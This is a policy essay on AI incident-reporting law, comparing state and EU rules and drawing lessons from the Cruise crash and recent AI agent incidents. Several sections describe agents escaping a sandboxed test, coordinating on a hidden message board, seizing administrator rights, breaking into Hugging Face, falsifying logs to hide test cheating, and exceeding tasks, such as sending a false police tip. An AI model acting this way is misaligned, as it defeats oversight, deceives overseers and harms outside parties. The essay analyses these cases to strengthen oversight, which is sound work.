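California and New York cover unreleased models, because their laws define a frontier developer as anyone who has begun to train a frontier model, and their report forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. But they require reports only for incidents involving extreme harm or a special kind of deception. The EU sets a much lower threshold for harm but may not cover unreleased models. A new law could combine the states' coverage of models with the EU's threshold.

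| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must report** | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| **Trigger** | Death, injury or catastrophe, or deception showing greater catastrophic risk | Same as California | Essentially the same | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the Code of Practice adds cyber incidents |
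| **Near misses** | Only some deception | Only some deception | Only some deception | Not clearly covered |
| **Unreleased models** | Covered | Covered | Covered | Disputed |
| **Deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| **If death or serious injury is imminent** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in Article 55 |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
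| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Reportedly $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's act is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is less certain when incident reporting will begin in Illinois. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives 1 January 2027 as the act's effective date but notes that many duties begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that start in 2028, while Fischer and Presta expect it at the start of 2027. Developers would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

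### Who should have to report

All four laws put the duty on the company that trained the model. That makes sense when agents escape from the developer's own test, because nobody else has the logs. It works less well for the pharmacy's app, because the pharmacy will hear from injured customers first and the developer may never hear at all. None of the three state acts requires deployers to report. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act separately requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains.

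A simple remedy would be to require deployers to tell both the developer and the authority about any death or serious injury they have reason to connect with the model. They would not have to determine the cause. The pharmacy could report that a customer had taken ten times the correct dose on the app's advice, and the developer would then find out whether the fault lay in the model, the pharmacy's instructions to it or an outdated drug list.

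### The argument for reporting near misses

GovAI recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives the usual reason for including near misses, that they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing and not just what failed once in an accident.

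OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In May, agents began leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an agent test but decided not to stop the test. On 5 July, after Artifactory crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July.

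None of this met California's definition of an incident, at least as officials appear to have interpreted it for the later attack. If the law had covered near misses, and the deadline had run from the day OpenAI's staff saw each warning, reports might have been due before the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

| Warning | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
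| **About 26 May:** message board and forbidden internet access | 29 May | 10 June |
| **27 June:** security alert traced to an agent test | 30 June | 12 July |
| **5 July:** agents found to have administrator control | 8 July | 20 July |

All three reports would have arrived before the break-in under a 72-hour deadline, but only the report on the May events would have arrived in time under California's 15-day deadline.

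It is much harder to say whether the reports would have prevented anything. A regulator who received a short statement on 8 July would have had three days to understand something that OpenAI's staff had misjudged. OpenAI acknowledges that the managers responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the significance of the message board. The May report seems more promising, because it would have left about six weeks to ask questions. Writing it would also have required someone at OpenAI to explain why agents in a supposedly closed environment were reaching the internet. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

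### Volume, vagueness and unread reports

New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition, which covered any event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The governor negotiated an amendment as a condition of approving the bill, and the state adopted the amendment in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. It replaced the "increased risk" phrase with California's four clauses.

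Under the original wording, a cautious developer might have reported hundreds of worrying test results and a less cautious one none, because almost any such result is evidence of increased risk. Companies already complain that the EU's definition is vague, according to DLA Piper, even though that definition, unlike the original wording, requires some harm.

Volume is an even bigger problem, because a serious warning could easily go unread among thousands of reports. Suppose five developers each run 100,000 agent tests a day, and in one test in 10,000 an agent tries to get around a control. There would be 50 attempts a day, or about 18,000 a year. If every attempt were reported and an official spent four hours on each report, the work would take 73,000 hours a year. That would require about 46 full-time staff, ten more than the Commission's whole evaluation unit had in July.

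This argument is strong against reporting every attempt, but much weaker against reporting only those that succeed. If one attempt in 100 gets past a control, the same five developers would file about 180 reports a year, which one official could read in less than half a year. Developers could report the number of failed attempts in the quarterly risk summaries that the three states already require from large developers, and the regulator could look into any sudden rise.

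Drafters can deal with vagueness by listing events that an engineer can recognize, rather than asking developers to judge the level of risk. A developer might have to report whenever an agent:

- reaches a network or system that the developer had blocked;
- uses login credentials that nobody gave it;
- gains administrator rights without permission;
- disables monitoring or alters the logs.

Before 8 July, OpenAI's agents had done everything on this list except the last item. The list would not have covered the pharmacy's dosing errors, because they involve no escape. For products already in use, a similar rule could cover any error that would have caused death or serious injury if someone had not caught it, such as a tenfold overdose that a pharmacist noticed at the counter.

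A fixed list of reportable incidents will miss new kinds of failure, so the regulator should be able to add to it without waiting for the legislature. It should also be able to remove any item that produces many reports and few lessons. If the regulator has both powers, the case for near-miss reporting seems stronger than the case against it.

### When the deadline should start

A short deadline achieves little if the developer can choose when it starts. California's 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident, and a developer might claim that it discovered nothing until it finished investigating. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first. Illinois also uses the reasonable-belief test, according to Levi and colleagues.

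The difference matters because companies tend to wait for complete answers. One of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologized for finishing its internal investigation before sharing preliminary findings.

The law should require two reports, because developers can fairly object that one written within three days will contain mistakes. The first would give only the known facts, and a fuller one would follow after perhaps 30 days. California and New York come close to this by allowing a developer to amend its first report, but they don't require it to.

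Neither starting point helps if the developer fails to notice the incident. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Even a 24-hour deadline would not have started until two months after the tip. The law could start the clock when a developer with reasonable monitoring would have noticed the incident, but a regulator would have to prove what reasonable monitoring involves.

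The rule for emergencies has a different flaw. California and New York require a developer to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". Read literally, the rule covers only events that are already critical safety incidents, which usually means that someone has already died or been injured. A developer that sees that a model is about to cause its first injury might have no duty to warn anyone. A court might read the words more generously, but a drafter can avoid the problem by applying the 24-hour rule to any event that poses such a risk.

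New York's 72-hour deadline may have more influence than California's. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard. If they do, 72 hours will become the normal deadline in the United States.

### Who receives the report and who else may read it

OpenAI sent its notice about the Australian breach to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. The American acts at least specify who receives reports. California and Illinois chose emergency agencies, which are used to responding quickly but may know little about AI. New York is creating a specialist office inside its financial regulator. That office seems the better choice for analyzing near misses, provided it can reach the police and emergency services at any hour.

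In California and New York, the form requires only the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes nearly identical contents. These details are enough to give warning, but too few for anyone else to learn from the failure. The fuller report should identify the model and version, explain how the developer noticed the problem, name the outside systems involved and list the safeguards that failed.

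California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government, including federal agencies in California. The public will receive only an annual summary of anonymous, combined figures, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Secrecy makes sense while a flaw can still be exploited, and it may encourage developers to be frank. But combined figures from a handful of companies may reveal almost nothing, since any detailed description of an incident would identify the developer.

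California's act also doesn't require the developer to tell the victim. OpenAI told Hugging Face voluntarily. A company whose systems an AI agent has entered needs to know at once so that it can change its passwords and check for damage. The law should require the developer to contact the company without waiting for the regulator.

Other developers also need the technical lessons from an incident. GovAI wants developers to submit plans for fixing what went wrong, regulators to check that developers follow them, and a way to share the lessons across the industry. A regulator could share these lessons in a short technical bulletin that describes the flaw and the repair without naming the company.

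### What it costs to stay silent

California's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes. New York's original bill allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Willkie. The amendment reduced these limits to $1 million and $3 million, according to the governor's announcement. Illinois's maximum is $3 million, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI*, which described the bill before the governor signed it. The EU could fine the same developer up to 3% of its turnover, or about $600 million.

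California's penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, although every frontier developer must report incidents. A smaller developer that failed to report one would break the law, but the act sets no fine for it.

The fine also has to outweigh the cost of reporting. Hoefer observes that a candid report may show what engineers knew and when, which could help someone suing the developer as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. A developer that expects a report to cost it tens of millions in lawsuits and lost business has little reason to file one just to avoid a $1 million fine. A daily penalty that runs until the developer reports would help, because hiding an incident for a year would then cost far more than reporting it a day late. Protecting those who report could also reduce the cost of reporting. According to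 act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### The federal position in the United States

No federal statute generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behavior by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes several narrower rules. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Some healthcare and financial companies must report leaks of personal information, and all 50 states have laws on such leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about safety. But a developer that discovers alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if the behavior did not harm anyone's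 data, finances or health.

The White House began to fill this gap in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one online. The department processed none of the applications. Hoefer reports that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

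The demand was not a statutory duty, and at the end of November Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report escapes by AI agents. Merken and Scarcella mention a bill that would require reports of behavior such as attempts to evade human oversight.

The day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two federal security agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the measures its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. It does not require harm to outsiders. The visa applications and the Hugging Face attack both appear to fit the definition. The guidance excludes cases where an attacker's instructions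 were the main cause, such as a prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in text that the agent reads.

The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. This definition is broader than the list of events suggested above and would be hard to enforce as law, since developers could disagree about what was foreseeable. That matters less in a voluntary scheme, where developers don't face fines for misjudging an event.

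Federal guidance could still gain some legal force through the states. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are at least as strict as the state's. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard instead, and breaking it would violate California law. New York's new office has the same power to designate a standard. The October guidance may not qualify as it stands, because it is voluntary and the states would have to find it at least equivalent to their own rules. If the process Michael is designing produces firm deadlines and a broad definition of an incident, either state could designate it without passing a new law, though only developers that opted in would have to follow it.

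## Finding incidents the developer does not report

The three state reporting laws rely on developers to report incidents, but a developer may not notice an incident, may decide that it is too minor to report or may hide it. Anthropic took about two months to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI realized that its own models had broken into Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

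GovAI observes that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements. The reporting duties may still be working, since California and New York keep the reports confidential. But these sources show that people outside the developer often know something about an incident. In the best-documented case of an incomplete report, which involved a driverless car, regulators found the omission by talking to each other.

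### How regulators learned what Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how it had dealt with regulators, and published the firm's report (Cruise, 2024). Before the company briefed officials the day after the crash, more than 100 employees knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", so they didn't mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with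 news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision.

The dragging came to light over the following month. Luu, a software engineer who published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, gives a detailed timeline, and the authorities' own documents supply the rest:

- **3 October:** The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, received the full video. About an hour later, Cruise sent it a written report that left out the dragging. City police, fire and transit officials saw the video that afternoon and asked about the dragging.
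- **6 October:** Forbes reported the dragging, citing a local politician. Cruise had declined to comment and stood by its original press release.
- **10 October:** California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise for a more complete video. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) explains that it had learned of the car's second movement only from another agency. A spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the agency was NHTSA.
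- **11 October:** Staff at the state's utilities commission, which also licenses driverless taxis, learned from the DMV that a longer video existed, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). The same day, Cruise sent NHTSA a second report without the dragging. Luu notes that nobody had told the paralegal who filed it to add this.
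- **3 November:** Cruise filed its first written report to NHTSA that described the dragging.

The authorities could work out what happened because the accident took place on a public street, in front of cameras, and firefighters had to free the victim. When an AI agent misbehaves on a developer's internal network, there may be no witnesses except the developer's staff. An AI regulator would therefore need to work harder to find other sources, and it would need to share what it learns with other agencies, as NHTSA and the DMV did.

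### What each authority imposed

The DMV's suspension of Cruise's permits was probably the most costly penalty, far more so than the fines, because it stopped the company's driverless taxi business in California.

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| **DMV** | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| **Utilities commission** | $112,500 |
| **NHTSA** | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
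| **Federal prosecutors** | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The utilities commission fined Cruise $7,500, the maximum allowed according to Claims Journal (2024), for each of the 15 days the company withheld information. The three fines totaled about $2.1 million. General Motors reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024).

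Cruise's own review, by Quinn Emanuel, concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, though the firm had interviewed none of them. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if Cruise cooperated, paid the fine and improved its compliance. Given Cruise's admission, the review looks too generous.

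### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA could penalize the omission because it already had a reporting rule for automated vehicles. Its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires the carmakers and operators it names to report certain crashes if the automated system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise describes the reporting deadlines in force in 2023, and NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed them from June 2025.

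| | In October 2023 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **First report of a serious crash** | Within one day | Within five days |
| **Updates** | On the tenth day, then monthly if there was new information | Monthly, if there is new information |
| **Minor damage by a driverless car** | No minimum damage | Monthly report if damage exceeds $1,000, or in certain kinds of crash if it is less |
| **Several companies connected with one crash** | Each had to report | Usually only one has to report |

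Serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to a hospital, set off an air bag or involve hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Five days still seems fast enough to find patterns across many crashes, but it is slow for a fault that could injure someone else the next day in another car running the same software.

The order's definition of notice is its most useful idea for AI law. The reporting deadline starts when a company receives information about a crash from any source, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified it. If California used this rule instead of starting the deadline at discovery, a regulator that received a complaint about the pharmacy's app could forward it to the developer, which would then have to report. The developer could no longer claim that it knew nothing, though it could state in its report that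 it disputed the complaint.

Companies that violate the order also face a daily penalty, currently up to $27,874 per violation and capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. Leaving one false report uncorrected for 31 days could therefore cost a company up to about $864,000. NHTSA publishes most of what it receives and lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items, including the written description of the crash.

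Even so, NHTSA does not know how many crashes it is missing. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that manufacturers may never hear about crashes in privately owned cars with driver-assistance systems unless the owner tells them. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically send it crash data may therefore appear to have more crashes than a competitor that relies on complaints. For the same reason, AI developers that monitor their models closely could look worse than those that do not.

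### Who else can see an incident

The law currently does little to encourage reports from anyone except the developer.

| Source | What it can see | What it may miss | Duty or protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Injured people and breached companies** | The harm | That an AI system caused it | No duty; New York's law provides a channel for the public |
| **Deployers** | Complaints and their own logs | The developer's internal tests | No duty in the three state acts |
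| **Users and researchers** | Failures in public products | Unreleased models | Terms of service may forbid testing |
| **Employees** | Internal tests and decisions | Harm to customers | California protects some safety staff |
| **Cloud and security firms** | Break-ins and unusual traffic | What the agent was supposed to do | No duty in the three state acts |
| **Hospitals** | Injuries | That a patient followed a chatbot's advice | US duty covers medical devices |
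| **Public databases** | Incidents in the news | Incidents without publicity | No duty |

Victims often cannot tell where the harm came from. The Philadelphia police, for example, learned from Anthropic that a model had sent them a false tip. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to the company that runs it, which would help victims and security firms know whom to contact.

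When only a developer's staff can use a model, they are often the only witnesses to an incident. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell their managers, the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

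This protection may not cover contractors or engineers on product teams. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of the law, but a near miss that the developer had no duty to report may not be a violation. An AI law could cover these cases by protecting anyone who works for a developer, including contractors, when they report an event they reasonably believe is on the regulator's list of serious incidents and near misses.

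Government evaluators can also find incidents. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published an incident report on agents during cyber testing, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

Experience with medical devices supports extending the duty to report beyond the manufacturer. American manufacturers have had to report serious problems to the Food and Drug Administration since 1984. Two years later, the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the agency, and that more serious problems were less likely to reach it. In 1990, Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries involving devices. The 1% figure is old and is not direct evidence about AI, but it shows that a regulator can miss nearly all the problems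 customers see when only manufacturers have to report them.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

A regulator with two separate lists of incidents can estimate how many other incidents are on neither. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and later count how many animals in a new catch are marked.

Suppose developers have reported 60 incidents, hospitals and deployers have reported 40, and 12 appear on both lists. Developers have therefore reported 12 of the 40 incidents that outsiders know about, or 30%. If they have also reported 30% of all incidents, their 60 reports represent a total of 200:

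60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so an estimated 112 are missing from both. The estimate is imprecise because only 12 incidents appear on both lists, and a standard 95% interval for the total number of incidents runs from about 120 to 265.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. This is rarely true. Conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

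For example, suppose there were really 500 incidents, of which 100 made the news. Developers reported 40 of the publicized incidents and 20 of the other 400, while outsiders reported 30 and 10. If the lists were independent within each group, the expected overlap would be 12 publicized incidents and 0.5 unpublicized ones. The regulator would see almost the same figures as before and estimate a total of about 190 instead of 500.

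Public databases are especially prone to this error. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor both draw on news coverage, so a large overlap between them may only mean that both used the same articles.

If sources avoid repeating each other's incidents, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. A hospital, for example, might not report an overdose that it thinks the developer has already reported. Under NHTSA's 2025 change, usually only one company reports each crash, which saves paperwork but also makes any estimate based on comparing the companies' lists too high. Matching mistakes also affect the estimate. If the regulator failed to recognize three of the 12 shared incidents because the two reports described them differently, the estimate would rise from 200 to 267.

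A third list can help show whether two sources tend to record the same events. The regulator can also estimate publicized and obscure incidents separately, but in the example probably no obscure incident would appear on both lists, so it could not calculate a total for them. None of these estimates can include incidents that every source had no way of detecting, such as an agent's escape inside a developer's network that employees missed or kept quiet about.

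A regulator should therefore use the result to decide how much effort to put into looking for unreported incidents, not to calculate a fine. The 28 incidents that only outsiders reported are more useful for enforcement because the regulator can ask the developer about each one, although some will fall below the legal threshold.

### METR's collection of agent incidents

Missing incidents also affect the best collection of agent misbehavior across companies, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, excluding tests designed to provoke such behavior. METR gathered the cases for an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes that assessment.

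Of the 44 incidents, 18 came from METR's tests of the companies' models, 21 from safety documents that Anthropic published with its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Participating companies shared the other two anonymously. Anthropic may account for most of the public cases because it disclosed more, so its large share does not show that its agents behave worse. METR chose its 18 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. The collection therefore shows what agents can do, but not how often they do it or which company's agents do it most.

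In 25 cases, the agent both exceeded its authority and was deceptive. In five, its deception could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident on the list. But an agent that hid its actions successfully would not be on the list, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

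Capture-recapture would not work on this collection, because METR's three sources cover mostly different activities and the published breakdown shows no overlap. An estimate would require developers to give METR or a regulator a full list of the incidents they had found, to compare with a separate search of the same logs.

### Open models and agents without a large developer

Suppose the pharmacy had built its app on a model whose weights anyone can download, and had run it on its own computers. The model's developer would have no logs and might never hear of an overdose. The pharmacy would have the evidence, but none of the three state acts would require it to report.

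Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should cover the whole supply chain. They also object to basing laws on the computing power used in training, because an agent's risk depends more on how independently it acts, where people use it and what tools it has. Hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, and half of the agents people downloaded could operate in unrestricted environments. In June, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a malicious program that spreads between computers) that adapted its strategy as it spread.

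The argument for a channel that accepts reports about any model is strong, because a form on a website costs little and the person reporting may not know which model was involved. Requiring everyone who runs an agent to report is harder to justify, because the duty would cover students and small shops that have never heard of the law, and criminals would ignore it. A more practical duty would apply to businesses that run agents for customers and to platforms that distribute models or agent tools. They would have to report deaths, serious injuries and unauthorized access to other people's systems when they receive notice of them. Everyone else could report voluntarily.

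Matias and Zhang also point out that no standards exist for AI incidents, and call for infrastructure that makes reporting easier. A short common form could record the date, the product, the model and agent tool if known, what happened and any saved conversation. It would also help the regulator recognize when a hospital, a deployer and a security firm had reported the same incident.

Nobody can recall every copy of an open model, so reporting an incident that involves one will rarely get the problem fully fixed. The regulator can still warn other users, ask a platform to remove a dangerous agent tool, and tell security firms which signs of an attack to look for.

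## Investigating an incident when the developer holds the evidence

A regulator can learn from an incident report that something went wrong, but often not why. After the Hugging Face break-in, most of the evidence of what OpenAI's agents had done, and why, was on OpenAI's computers. In late July and August 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine part of it. They learned a good deal, but OpenAI set many of the terms of their access.

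### What an investigator needs

Suppose a customer of the pharmacy's app dies after taking ten times the correct dose. The investigator's most urgent task is to preserve the logs, because the pharmacy and the developer may routinely delete them. The logs should show the whole conversation, the time of each step, the pharmacy's instructions to the model and anything other software changed before the customer saw the answer.

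The investigator then has to find out which model gave the answer. The pharmacy may have switched models that week, or the app may send simple questions to a cheaper one. Agents are harder to identify, because thousands of copies of several models may be running at once and the victim may see only an internet address.

Staff can explain what isn't in the logs, such as which warnings they noticed and why they didn't act. With access to the model, an investigator can repeat the question that led to the death many times, change one detail and see whether the error disappears. The right remedy also depends on why the model acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was only trying to speed up a program, blocking destructive commands until a person approves them may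 be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the block, and the developer will need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

The investigator must also be free to choose the questions and publish the answers. A developer that chooses the questions can steer an inquiry away from its own mistakes even if every answer is accurate.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry

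Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their investigation of the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

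The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and whether the test contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. The agreement excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the company had handled its own investigation. It also covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems.

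The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. At first, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what agents thought and did, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the investigators took random messages from the board the agents used to communicate and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them.

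OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these, and the combined set came to about 1,300. With it, they identified the likely author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages. One miss in 100 means, with 95% confidence, that the authors of at most about 4.7% of messages were missing from the set. Investigators can use this check whenever they have two records of the same events. In the pharmacy case, they could take a random sample of customers' complaints and see whether the developer had handed over the matching conversations. The check cannot detect anything missing from both records.

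### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a security conference. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes what the outside inquiry added, including the number of agents and a different motive from the one media reports commonly gave, which was cheating on a test. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could disguise their cheating. OpenAI was not running the check they feared. Agents often recognized that the attack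 was outside their task, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a person.

Agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. The falsifications the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they might have missed more skillful ones. An investigator therefore cannot assume that an agent's log is accurate just because the developer has not altered it.

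OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It covered a longer period and explained why the company's monitoring had failed, but Forlini notes that it omitted the specific prompt OpenAI gave the agents. According to a critical review, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, it included almost none of the models' reasoning. The outside investigators did not see this report in advance, and their job did not include checking its claims.

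### What they could not establish

The investigators could not query the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This caution is understandable, since the model had just hacked another company, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would have behaved differently if, for example, all its tasks had been solvable.

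The records also had gaps. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate it. They also estimated that 3% to 4% of the agents' activity was lost when their computing environments reset. On 6 July, the day after a security investigation began, OpenAI replaced the service that the agents had been using as a message board with a fresh copy, which erased the earlier messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, though OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps.

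Even the main message board may not have been intact. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

The investigators had a lot of material and little time, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Checking a sample of its work with another developer's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let that model see the transcripts.

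### Whether the inquiry was independent

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. Some readers disagreed in the comments on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One wrote that nobody could call the report independent in any sense, because OpenAI could redact it and the investigators' future access depended on the company's goodwill. Another complained that the team was too small and the scope too narrow.

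OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private one. But the investigators stated that, apart from redactions they had noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, so the redactions are unlikely to have distorted the findings.

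More seriously, the investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledge that this affected their judgment while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and their persistence in asking for better data is a good reason to trust their answers to the seven questions. But the critics are right about the terms, because an inquiry that cannot examine the developer's safeguards or its response is a poor substitute for one with legal powers.

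### How a statutory accident investigator works

The critic who said the inquiry was not independent wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents. Federal law lets the board's investigators enter an accident site, inspect a company's records and facilities, and compel witnesses to testify. The board alone decides how to test the wreckage, who does the testing and who may watch.

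The companies involved still play a large part. The board can invite the aircraft's manufacturer, the airline and others to lend it technical specialists, because it cannot employ experts on every kind of aircraft. These companies, known as parties, may propose findings but do not write the board's analysis, and they may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them. The board can remove a party that breaks the rules. In 2018, it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's driver-assistance system, because Tesla had released information about the crash without approval. The board still completed that investigation, whereas the METR and Redwood inquiry would have ended if OpenAI had withdrawn its cooperation.

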